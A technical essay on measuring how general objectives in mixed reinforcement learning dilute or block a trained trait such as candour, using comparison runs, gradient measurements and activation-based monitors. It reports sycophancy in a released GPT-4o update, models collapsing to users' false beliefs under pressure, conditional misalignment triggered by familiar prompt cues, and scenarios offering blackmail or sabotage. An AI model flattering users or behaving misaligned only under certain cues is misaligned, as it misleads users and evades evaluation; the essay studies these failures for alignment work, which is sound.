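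OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the update, roughly as one would expect of a model trained on thumbs-up clicks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try models early.

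OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no gradient measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs reward conflicted with the primary one or only took a larger share of the update. OpenAI also doesn't report the kind of comparison run needed to settle such questions, one that drops the thumbs reward and keeps everything else the same, so even that reward's role is a well-informed guess.

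### The five runs

Suppose a developer scores candour as the percentage of flawed business plans for which the model names the flaw, and the model starts at 40%. Every training step uses 64 prompts, and the mixed runs divide them equally between candour prompts and general ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Steps | Trait prompts | General prompts | Score if diluted | Score if blocked |
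|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-only | 200 | 0 | 12,800 | 38 | 38 |
| Trait-only | 200 | 12,800 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Mixed, same total budget | 200 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed, same number of trait prompts | 400 | 12,800 | 12,800 | 79 | 60 |
| Longer mixed run | 800 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 80 | 60 |

After 200 steps the mixed model is 20 points behind the trait-only model, but it has also seen half as many candour prompts. Doubling the run to 400 steps gives it the same number. If the score then reaches 79, the trait was diluted, and if it stays at 60, the trait was blocked. The 800-step run is for scores in between, such as 66, which might still be climbing or levelling off. Some plateaus eventually end, so even a flat score up to step 800 shows blocking only over that length of training.

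The general-only run shows how the general objectives affect candour without the trait reward. A fall from 40 to 38 is negligible. If candour fell to 20 instead, a mixed run that stayed at 40 would be evidence that the trait reward was offsetting a large loss. If candour rose to 60, the mixed run's whole gain might have come from the general objectives.

In a reversal, the mixed score drops below 40. If the trait-only score also drops, the cause is probably the trait reward or its judge, and the other objectives may not be contributing to the drop.

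Running only one of the mixed comparisons saves money but can mislead, because the answer can depend on the baseline. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in one setting, vision networks trained on four tasks did 10.7% worse on average than four single-task networks of the same size, but 4.9% better than four single-task networks a quarter of the size. That comparison concerned computation per image, but the same ambiguity arises with training samples. A mixed run can do worse than trait-only training after the same number of steps, yet just as well after the same number of trait prompts.

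Some details of the set-up can spoil the comparison. Doubling the batch to 64 prompts of each kind for 200 steps would match the number of trait prompts, but it is a different test. The batch gradient is an average, so half of it would still come from general prompts, and by the first-order rule the trait would move only about as far as in the run that scored 60. The longer runs also need their own learning-rate schedules, because if the learning rate reaches zero at step 200, later steps change nothing and every trait looks blocked.

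When candour prompts make up only 5% of each batch, the mixed run would need 4,000 steps to use as many of them as the trait-only run. It takes less compute to plot the trait score against the number of trait prompts used so far and compare the early parts of the curves. If the mixed run is only short of trait prompts, the two curves should roughly coincide. If its curve rises more slowly but keeps rising, the optimizer is probably shrinking the trait's contribution. If it flattens early, the trait may be blocked.

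When each response receives several rewards, every response is both a trait sample and a general one, so a single run replaces the two shorter mixed runs. The trait-only run uses the same prompts with the weights on the general rewards set to zero.

If the trait is blocked, the developer still has to find the general objective responsible. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers usually train with and without an RL environment when they suspect it causes a problem. Removing one objective at a time from the full mixture can reveal combined effects that OpenAI's separate tests of each GPT-4o change missed. This method fails if two rewards can each suppress candour on their own, because removing either one will make no difference.

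### How far apart two scores must be

In the table, 79 and 80 count as the same result. That is reasonable if the test is noisy enough, but few studies of character report how noisy their tests are. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the noise for two small open models after supervised fine-tuning on mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice. One test measured whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, using 30 questions with six wordings each.

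Kaplan began with a null test, which puts every question to the same model twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points. To be detected 80% of the time, a real change had to be about 3 points for a model that already gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models nearer the middle of the scale. If this threshold is 8 points, a candour score that moves from 60 to 66 when the run doubles would not distinguish dilution from blocking. Halving the threshold takes four times as many questions, and rewording old questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones because a model tends to answer the different wordings alike.

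Judge error accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. A consistent bias in the judge cancels when the same judge scores both runs, unless the general objectives change something that triggers the bias. For example, a preference reward might make replies longer, and a judge biased toward long replies would then overrate the mixed model's candour. The judge should differ from the grader used in training, since the model may have learned to satisfy that grader's quirks.

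Asking more questions doesn't account for variation between training runs. When Kaplan repeated fine-tunes with new random seeds, the models' behaviour matched within the margin of error, but those models learned from a fixed set of texts. In RL the model generates its own training examples, so small early differences can presumably grow. Using three seeds for each of the five runs would mean fifteen training runs. A developer who can't do that many should at least repeat the trait-only run and the mixed run with the same number of trait prompts, because the diagnosis depends mainly on the difference between them.

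The last problem is that scores can reach a ceiling. If both models score 97, the test can't show whether one has less of the trait. Kaplan tried a finer scale, from 1 to 7, but 97% of the replies from the model trained on correct advice got a 7. Harder questions are a better remedy. A related problem arises when the original model already has the trait, because the trait-only run may then produce almost no gain for other objectives to hold back. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eleven personas. Training for sycophancy raised the sycophancy rating by 241 points, but training for goodness raised the goodness rating by only 15, probably because the original model was already trained to be good.

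### Measuring the trait

The most direct way to measure a trait is to observe the model's behaviour in scenarios it hasn't trained on. Asking the model about its own character is much less reliable. Maiya and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between models' self-reports and how people perceive those models, so they measured the traits that models chose to express.

New scenarios can still be too similar to the training prompts. Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce how often Claude Sonnet 4 took an unethical option, such as blackmail or sabotage, when a fictional scenario offered one. Supervised training on similar scenarios, with responses that explained the model's values, cut the rate from 22% to about 3%, and then to about 1% with more data. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, did about as well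 on that test. It also did better on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, a difference that the original scenarios alone would not have shown.

A test set for candour should include flawed essays, code and travel plans as well as flawed business plans. It should also include sound plans, because otherwise a model that reports a fatal flaw in everything would get a perfect score.

#### Pressure over many turns

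A model may name the flaw and then back down when the user objects. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a test of this, SYCON Bench, which has 500 prompts with five turns of conversation each. It records the turn at which the model first backs down and how often it changes its position.

Five turns may be too few to show whether a model will hold its position. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a stubborn user who is wrong and who answers each reply from the tested model with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. A judge scores each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (asserts the user's false belief outright), and a score of 0 counts as a collapse. Depending on the model and the type of question, 0% to 57% of conversations collapsed within five turns and 20% to 97% within 25.

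Short tests can also hide differences between models. On questions with a false premise, Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed in 51% of conversations within five turns and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 50%. By turn ten, the rates were 93% and 76%. A mixed run and a trait-only run could likewise look similar at turn five but differ by turn ten.

These tests measure knowledge as well as character. Some models in SPINE got the answer wrong before the user applied any pressure, and SPINE includes those cases in the collapse rate but also reports them separately. The distinction matters in mixed RL because general training that teaches the model more facts would lower the collapse rate without making the model any firmer. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is another source of error. It was also one of the models under test, and it agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

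The more basic weakness is that a stubborn model can score well. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces another multi-turn test, criticises SYCON Bench because its user never gives a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignores good arguments scores as well as one that resists only unjustified pressure. The same seems true of SPINE, where the user is always mistaken. In the food-van case, some test users should reply that they have already renegotiated the loan, and the model should then withdraw its objection.

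#### Directions in the model's activations

Behavioural tests are slow to run at every checkpoint, so some researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used such vectors to follow seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that oppose it, and paired each with 30 questions. This gives 150 activations on each side, with averages $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$. The trait's direction $d$ and the reading $s_k$ at checkpoint $k$ are then

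$$d=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert},\qquad s_k=\bar h_k\cdot d$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the checkpoint's average activation on 115 neutral prompts. The change in $s_k$ since the start of training shows how far the model has moved along the trait's direction. From the seven changes together, the researchers predicted which checkpoints had become broadly misaligned. They missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones.

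A single reading is much harder to interpret because the seven directions overlap and harmless training also moves the model along them. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning one model on correct medical advice made its behaviour no worse, but shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as harmful advice then added. Two fine-tunes on the same data could also differ by around 20% of the full shift on some traits. The general-only run is the natural control for a mixed run. If candour readings rise equally in both, the rise isn't evidence that the model is learning candour.

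The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the model towards a misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved it slightly away from that persona. Nghiem and colleagues also warn that a monitor may need recalibrating when the training method changes, though they tested supervised training, not RL.

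*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader measure. The researchers told three models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each. The axis runs from the average character to the model's default assistant, and projecting a reply's activations onto it shows when the model slips out of its usual role. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in role, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. The axis can help test whether a trained character stays steady over a long conversation, but not whether the character is candid, because a flattering assistant may be just as assistant-like as an honest one.

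Even a good activation measure is indirect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats its vectors as a summary of the model's representations and leaves the mechanism to future work. A rise in the measure is a good reason to run the behavioural tests sooner, but not a reason to skip them.

### Traits that appear only on familiar prompts

A mixed run can pass all the business-plan tests described so far and still fail to give the model a lasting trait, because the model may have learned to be candid about business plans but agreeable about everything else.

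Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern with bad traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then added a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. With this prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

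These experiments used supervised training, and no one seems to have repeated them with a desirable trait in mixed RL. But mixed RL with separate prompt sets creates similar conditions, because the trait prompts resemble each other and differ from the general ones. If the general objectives reward agreeableness, a model can score well on both kinds of prompt by behaving differently on each. Strong interference early in training could therefore leave the trait confined to the trait prompts, and the training would look successful if tested only on those prompts. This isn't inevitable, since the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on health conversations spread well beyond them.

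The fishing-trip comparison suggests a way to test for this. The developer writes pairs of requests that call equally for candour, only one of which resembles the trait-training prompts, and gives both to the mixed and trait-only models. Suppose the mixed model scores 79 for candour on business plans, which resemble the training prompts, and 48 on wedding speeches, while the trait-only model scores 80 and 72. Candour weakens in both models away from the training prompts, as most traits do. The 24-point gap between the models on wedding speeches is the evidence of interference, and a test using only business plans would have missed it.

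Reasoning can also hide the effects of training. Kaplan fine-tuned a model that can reason before it answers on a dataset in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers on the resource-seeking test were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. A developer who trains candour with reasoning on should therefore also test it with reasoning off.

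### What the trait does to everything else

Character training can also interfere with general helpfulness. A mixed run might reach 79 on candour but lose 5 points on instruction following. This loss is best measured against the general-only run after the same number of general prompts. Comparing with the original model would be misleading because the general objectives should have improved capabilities during training, so there may be a loss even if a capability score stays level.

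Capability benchmarks also miss changes in other traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* scores each of its eleven trained models against all eleven constitutions. Training raised the intended trait by 156 Elo points on average, but the sarcastic model gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Every persona except goodness lowered the goodness rating, including the "loving" persona. The experiment used one small model, trained it without RL, and tested it only on moral dilemmas, so these particular links between traits may not hold elsewhere. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* also found that training changed some neighbouring preferences but not others.

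Any further training can have side effects, whatever trait it targets. Kaplan's fine-tunes on correct medical advice made one model refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original. The reasoning model ran out of tokens before answering at least once on 30% of the questions, which had almost never happened before the fine-tuning. A developer who compared a candid model only with the original could easily attribute such changes to the candour training. The general-only run helps here too, because it had the same amount of general training but none in the trait.

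### Affinity tests

Five full runs, repeated for several seeds, take a lot of compute. Multi-task learning has methods that use less compute to find out which objectives help or hurt each other, which researchers call task affinity.

Standley and colleagues trained 31 networks, one for each possible combination of five vision tasks. The effects that tasks had on each other in a small network were almost uncorrelated with those in a larger one (0.08), so a comparison run on a small model may not show how a large one will behave. These effects were also uncorrelated with how well training on one task prepares a network for another, so success with sequential training does not necessarily predict success with joint training. Character training may also vary between models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* found that Gemma models took on a trained character much more readily than Qwen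 models, which suggests that each model family needs its own trait-only run.

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, needed only one training run. At intervals they took a trial step on task $i$ alone, measured the loss on task $j$, and compared it with the loss before the step:

$$Z_{i\to j}=1-\frac{L_j(\text{after a step on } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}$$

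A positive value means training on $i$ helps $j$. The measure is asymmetric, so preference training could hurt candour even if candour training doesn't hurt preference.

RL has rewards instead of losses, but for a reward between 0 and 1, the shortfall from 1 can replace the loss. Suppose one step on the preference reward lowers the average candour reward from 0.400 to 0.394. The shortfall rises from 0.600 to 0.606, so $Z=-0.01$. If the trial step uses a copy of the real optimizer's state, $Z$ includes the effects of Adam's rescaling and curvature, both of which the first-order rule leaves out.

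The difficulty is noise. To detect a fall of 0.006 by sampling new replies before and after the step, at the 80% standard that Kaplan uses, a developer would need roughly 105,000 independent replies from each version of the model. It is far cheaper to keep one set of replies and recompute their probabilities. If $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ after the step divided by its probability before, $r_i$ its candour reward and $b$ the average reward for its prompt, the change in candour is approximately

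$$\Delta J\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-b)(\rho_i-1)$$

If the step typically changes a reply's probability by about 5%, a few hundred replies give the same precision. The estimate becomes unreliable for larger steps because a few replies with very high ratios can dominate the average.

A single trial step can't predict a whole training run. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Fifty and colleagues found that nearly all tasks seemed to help each other at first, but these effects changed as training went on. Measuring every tenth step worked as well as measuring every step, but measuring only in the first quarter of training gave worse task groupings. Halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate also changed which tasks belonged together. Their experiments used fixed images, so they couldn't capture the slower damage that occurs in RL when candid replies become too rare to reinforce.

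Still, a developer could use repeated trial steps to notice early in a mixed run that one general reward keeps lowering candour, and then remove that objective first in a full comparison. Fifty and colleagues also tried grouping tasks by the cosine between their gradients, which did worse than trial steps on the face dataset and equally well on a larger dataset of indoor scenes.

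## Measuring the size and direction of each objective's gradient

By computing each objective's gradient separately at any checkpoint, a developer can look for two ways that general training might hold candour back. The general gradient might oppose the candour gradient, or it might just be much larger. These problems call for different remedies, and comparison runs can show that a mixed run is holding candour back but not why.

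### One backward pass per objective

A backward pass is the computation that turns a batch of scored responses into a gradient. Ordinary training runs it on the whole mixture and keeps only the sum. To separate the objectives, the developer freezes the model at a checkpoint, samples and scores responses, then runs one backward pass with the candour advantages and another with the general ones. The optimizer takes no step in between, so both gradients belong to the same parameters. Three numbers describe the pair:

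$$\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2,\qquad \langle g_{\text{trait}},g_{\text{gen}}\rangle$$

The length ratio and the cosine can be calculated from these three sums. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes all three at every update of a method that combines a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward. If a model is spread over many GPUs, each GPU computes the three sums for its own parameters, and the results are added across GPUs.

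When each response gets several rewards, the two objectives' advantages must add up to the advantages used in training. GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, so both objectives' rewards must be divided by that same number. In the food-van table with equal weights, the blunt reply had an advantage of +0.37, made up of +1.24 from candour and −0.87 from preference. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation would instead give +1.00 and −1.40, which add up to −0.40 and so have the wrong sign. It is best to measure the gradients at the first step after sampling, before ratio clipping takes effect. The KL penalty has its own gradient, which Fang and colleagues compute separately and count once.

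The extra computation needed to measure each objective's gradient depends on the form of mixed RL. When each objective has its own prompts, measuring can add almost no computation, because training already runs a backward pass over every prompt. *ASTOR* (2026), which studies RL on several coding tasks, collects each task's gradient during those passes. When several rewards score the same response, each reward needs its own backward pass over the same responses.

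Storing the gradients is also a problem, since each is as large as the model. *ASTOR* shrinks them by summing the gradient of each parameter matrix down to a single row. On a 7-billion-parameter model, cosines computed from the shrunken gradients closely matched those from the full gradients across 480 paired measurements. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, save compute by measuring only the model's last attention block. In a 3-billion-parameter model, they also checked the first and middle blocks and found that the same tasks had the largest gradients. That check covers only the gradients' lengths, and using one block to represent the whole model is riskier for the cosine.

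The cosine between two objectives' gradients differs a lot between parts of a network. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model jointly on maths, code, question answering and creative writing. Across the full model, the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout. But within single attention and MLP modules (the two main building blocks of each layer), some pairs of gradients consistently conflicted and others agreed.

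The full inner product is the sum of the modules' inner products, so conflict in one module can cancel agreement in another. The total would be the right measure if the optimizer simply added the gradients, but Adam rescales each parameter differently, so modules that cancel in the sum may not cancel in the update. The inner product is therefore worth recording by module, along with a second version in which each parameter's term is divided by Adam's $\sqrt{v_j}$.

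### Why noise hides conflict

A gradient computed from a batch is only an estimate. If $\hat g$ averages the contributions of $B$ independent samples, $g$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of one sample's contribution, then Wu and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2=\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

The last term adds up the noise in every parameter. Each parameter contributes very little, but there are billions of them, so the total can be far larger than the true squared length.

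If the two objectives use different prompts, their noise is independent and adds nothing, on average, to the inner product. But the noise makes both measured gradients longer. Since the cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, noise moves the measured cosine towards zero.

In an earlier example, the candour gradient had length 1, the general gradient had length 4, and the cosine between them was −0.3, which was enough to make candour decline. Suppose the developer measures these gradients on small batches, and noise adds 48 to the squared length of the candour gradient and 9 to that of the general gradient.

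| Quantity | True value | Typical measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length, candour | 1 | 49 |
| Squared length, general | 16 | 25 |
| Inner product | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Length ratio, general to candour | 4 | 0.7 |
| Cosine | −0.30 | −0.03 |

Candour's actual gradient is a quarter as long as the other objective's, and candour is getting worse. The measured values wrongly suggest that the two objectives are unrelated and that candour has the larger gradient.

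The developer can estimate how much of a reading is noise by splitting the candour prompts into two random halves and computing a gradient from each. Both halves estimate the same true gradient, so without noise their cosine would be 1. If the batches in the table are such halves, their cosine is 1/49, or about 0.02. This is the noise floor for candour, the value that even perfect agreement would produce. By comparison, a cosine of −0.03 with the general gradient is a strong conflict. The halves must contain different prompts, not different responses to the same prompts, because GRPO computes the advantages for each prompt's group of responses together.

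The same split provides a correction. The noise in the two halves is independent, so their inner product averages out to the true squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle\hat g_1,\hat g_2\rangle=\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Wu and colleagues use this to estimate lengths. The same algebra also corrects the cosine. Let $c_{tg}$ be the measured cosine between a candour half and a general half, and let $c_{tt}$ and $c_{gg}$ be the cosines between the two halves of each objective. Then

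$$\cos\varphi\;\approx\;\frac{c_{tg}}{\sqrt{c_{tt}\,c_{gg}}}$$

In the example, $c_{gg}$ is 16/25, or 0.64, and the formula gives $-0.034/\sqrt{0.0204\times0.64}$, which recovers the true −0.3.

The correction removes the bias, but the estimates are still noisy. If the noise in the candour halves were spread evenly over 10,000 independent directions, their inner product would typically differ from its true value of 1 by about 0.5, and would sometimes be negative. Wu and colleagues smooth their estimates over many steps and treat a negative squared length as zero. For the cosine, it is safer to average the inner products over a few dozen readings before dividing, because dividing by a single noisy number near zero can give almost any value.

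The uncorrected length is still worth keeping because gradient clipping acts on the gradient with its noise included. A noisy candour gradient can trigger clipping and shrink the whole update even when its true length is tiny.

When both gradients are estimated from the same responses, their noise is correlated and no longer averages out of the inner product. For example, a reply that is unusually candid and unusually well liked pushes both gradients in the same direction. The cosine then drifts towards the correlation between the two sets of advantages, and a few dozen replies can make it look strongly positive or negative. Estimating the candour gradient from one half of the prompts and the preference gradient from the other half avoids this.

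### A longer gradient does not mean faster learning

Wu and colleagues used their corrected estimates to compare tasks in mixed RL. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, using rewards from programs that checked the answers. One mixture had four tasks: contest programming, the number puzzle Countdown, competition maths (the MATH dataset) and questions about financial tables. The other had three sets of maths problems, from basic arithmetic to hard competition questions. Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture, so differences in dataset size did not affect the comparison.

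The gradients were still very unequal. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH (about 3.9 times the length), and the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the other maths sets (about 5.7 times the length). Wu and colleagues point out that under plain gradient ascent, arithmetic in effect trained at 5.7 times the learning rate of the other tasks. With Adam, the advantage is harder to quantify because it depends on how much the tasks rely on the same parameters.

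An imbalance like this might be harmless if the tasks with long gradients were improving most. By the first-order rule, a task trained alone should gain in proportion to its squared gradient length. Wu and colleagues therefore measured each task's gain, defined as the average training reward shortly after a given step minus the average shortly before it. Programming had one of the lowest gains of the four tasks despite having the longest gradient. Arithmetic had the lowest gain of the three in the second half of training, when the model had little left to learn about it.

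The next experiment gave more of the batch to tasks with longer gradients, while keeping at least 10% for every task. If gradient length were a good guide to learning, average accuracy should have risen.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient length | Maths sets, equal sampling | Maths sets, by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
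| Llama 3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

The average fell in five of six cases. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that sampling by gradient length is always worse. But scores on tasks with short gradients sometimes fell a lot. The score on the hardest maths set fell from 41.4% to 34.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the Countdown score fell from 50.0% to 42.5% in the smaller Qwen.

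Wu and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that the squared gradient length, divided by the improvement still available, stays between two constants that depend on the curvature of the task's objective. Within one task, the gradient therefore shrinks as less improvement remains. The constants differ between tasks, so a larger gradient on one task doesn't necessarily mean that more improvement is available there. They also tested whether the size of the advantages, the training reward, or the length of prompts and responses explained the differences between tasks. None of them did, and the cause remains unknown.

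None of these tasks involved character or a judge model. Still, if arithmetic and competition maths can differ by a factor of 33, there is little reason to expect candour and maths to be balanced by default. If the candour gradient is a fifth as long as the maths gradient, candour has little influence on the shared update, but it may still be far from learned, and multiplying its weight by five may not be the right correction.

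### Maths and chat in the same batch

The experiment on gradient direction that comes closest to character training is by Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They mixed maths problems, which a program scored for correctness, with real users' chat prompts, which a preference-trained reward model scored. The chat reward is a general objective, but it is the kind of reward that might compete with candour.

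The main mixture was half maths and half chat. Each domain's prompts appeared twice, as they did in the single-domain runs, so the mixed run took about twice as many steps and saw as many prompts of each kind. This makes it the fairer of the two mixed comparisons described earlier, the one that rules out a mere shortage of prompts. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the chat average combines the three benchmarks to its right:

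| Training | Maths average | Chat average | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | −27.1 | 4.4 | 32.7 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 41.7 |
| Mixed 1:1 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 26.2 | 40.7 |

The mixed model is 2.4 points behind the maths specialist and 9.9 points behind the chat specialist. Almost all of the chat gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the mixed model's win rate against a reference model is less than half the specialist's. On WildBench, the mixed model is slightly ahead. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, as mixing lowered its WildBench score from 35.6 to 15.0 and raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.6 to 21.5. Mixing clearly changed how the models chat, but it's hard to say that it blocked a specific skill.

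The maths gap is also less certain than it looks. More than half of it comes from AIME, a 30-problem contest where each problem is worth 3.3 points. The maths-only run used a KL penalty at most a tenth as strong as the mixed run's, so its model could move further from the original regardless of the chat prompts' effect.

Cai and colleagues also tried ratios of 1:9 and 9:1. Maths scores rose steadily with the share of maths, but a model trained on 90% maths still scored below the maths specialist. Chat scores did not follow the share of chat in any simple way. If interference depended only on each objective's share of the batch, both scores should have followed their shares.

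To look for a cause, they measured the cosine between the maths and chat gradients during training. They report that conflicts were frequent, that the gradients differed in length, and that both the frequency and the severity of conflict varied between modules. They show the cosines as curves without giving an average, so it isn't clear how strong the conflict was. Altering the conflicting gradients module by module improved the overall scores, which is some evidence that the conflict mattered.

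The frequency of conflicts between tasks has to be judged against a baseline, because gradients can conflict just as often within one task, as in the vision experiments described earlier. The same seems true of GRPO. *GUPO* (2026) compares the gradients of different prompts within ordinary batches and reports negative cosines for 262 of 563 pairs, or 46.5%, close to the 50% expected from random directions. A count of conflicts between maths and chat is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also counts conflicts between two halves of the maths prompts.

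Objectives that people usually think of as rivals may not conflict. Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward on the same responses. When they added the two gradients together, the average cosine between them was 0.69 in the first third of training, 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last, and no update had a negative cosine. Some of that agreement may be shared noise, because both gradients were computed from the same responses. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which refusing is rarely the best answer. A set full of dangerous requests might give a very different cosine. A candour reward could likewise agree with user preference on sound business plans and oppose it on flawed ones, so it makes sense to measure the two kinds of prompt separately.

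The cosine's decline from 0.69 to 0.52 fits the pattern described earlier, in which a model first masters the prompts where two rewards agree. In the versions of Fang and colleagues' method that rebalance the two gradients, the cosine fell further and some updates did conflict late in training.

### Nearly orthogonal updates

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, seem to find the opposite of Cai and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on maths, science, coding and logic, each time from the same starting point. They computed the total weight change for each task (final parameters minus initial ones), then the cosine between the changes for different tasks. The cosines averaged around 0.00001 with RL. With supervised fine-tuning, they ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value, and some were negative.

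Two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so the RL updates were as unrelated as random directions. They were also much smaller than the updates from supervised fine-tuning. Their average length was 0.03, compared with 7.4, and about 20% of parameters moved by more than 0.00001, compared with 93%.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO centres advantages. Write $S_k=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $k$ more likely, and split it into the group's average direction $\bar S$ and a remainder $\delta S_k$. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so

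$$\frac1G\sum_k A_k S_k=\frac{\bar S}{G}\sum_k A_k+\frac1G\sum_k A_k\,\delta S_k=\frac1G\sum_k A_k\,\delta S_k$$

The average direction cancels, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, so whatever the examples share, within and across tasks, stays in the gradient.

Suppose a model has three parameters, and two responses to a maths problem have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), while two responses to a coding problem have gradients (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Averaging each pair, as supervised training would, gives (10, 0, 0) for both tasks, so the cosine between the tasks' gradients is 1. If the responses in each pair are first weighted by advantages of +1 and −1, the averages are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

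Centring does cancel what all the replies to a prompt have in common, but this doesn't imply that the gradients are orthogonal. In the example they are orthogonal only because the maths responses differ in the second parameter and the coding responses in the third. Suppose instead that the second parameter controls how flattering a reply is, and that for both an everyday chat prompt and a flawed business plan the model gives a flattering reply (10, 1, 0) and a blunt one (10, −1, 0). Preference rewards the flattering reply and candour rewards the blunt one. After centring, the gradients are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), with a cosine of −1. Centring doesn't remove this conflict because a character trait is mostly a matter of how the replies differ.

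The formal results have the same gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that the inner product of two tasks' gradients is at most $V_iV_j$, where $V_i$ measures how much responses to one prompt differ within task $i$. But these differences also limit the gradients' lengths, so the inner product can be small while the cosine is −1. They also bound the cosine, but this bound is low only if the remainders for different tasks are already nearly orthogonal. That is an assumption about the tasks, and they say it won't hold for every pair.

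A standard fact about policy gradients weakens the argument further. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over all the replies a model could give, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly zero because the probabilities always add up to one. So when a model learns from its own samples, the shared part averages out even without centring. This is not exact for these runs, which ignored the least likely words when sampling. Centring makes the gradient estimate much less noisy but hardly changes its average direction, so it doesn't remove a true conflict between two objectives.

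Zhu and colleagues themselves found an exception, which shows that even reasoning tasks with checkable answers can interfere with each other. They trained a model on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes, then combined its weight changes with those of the maths model. Compared with the separate models, accuracy fell by 4.0% on maths and 6.0% on the games. When they combined games with coding, accuracy fell by 3.3% and 4.9%.

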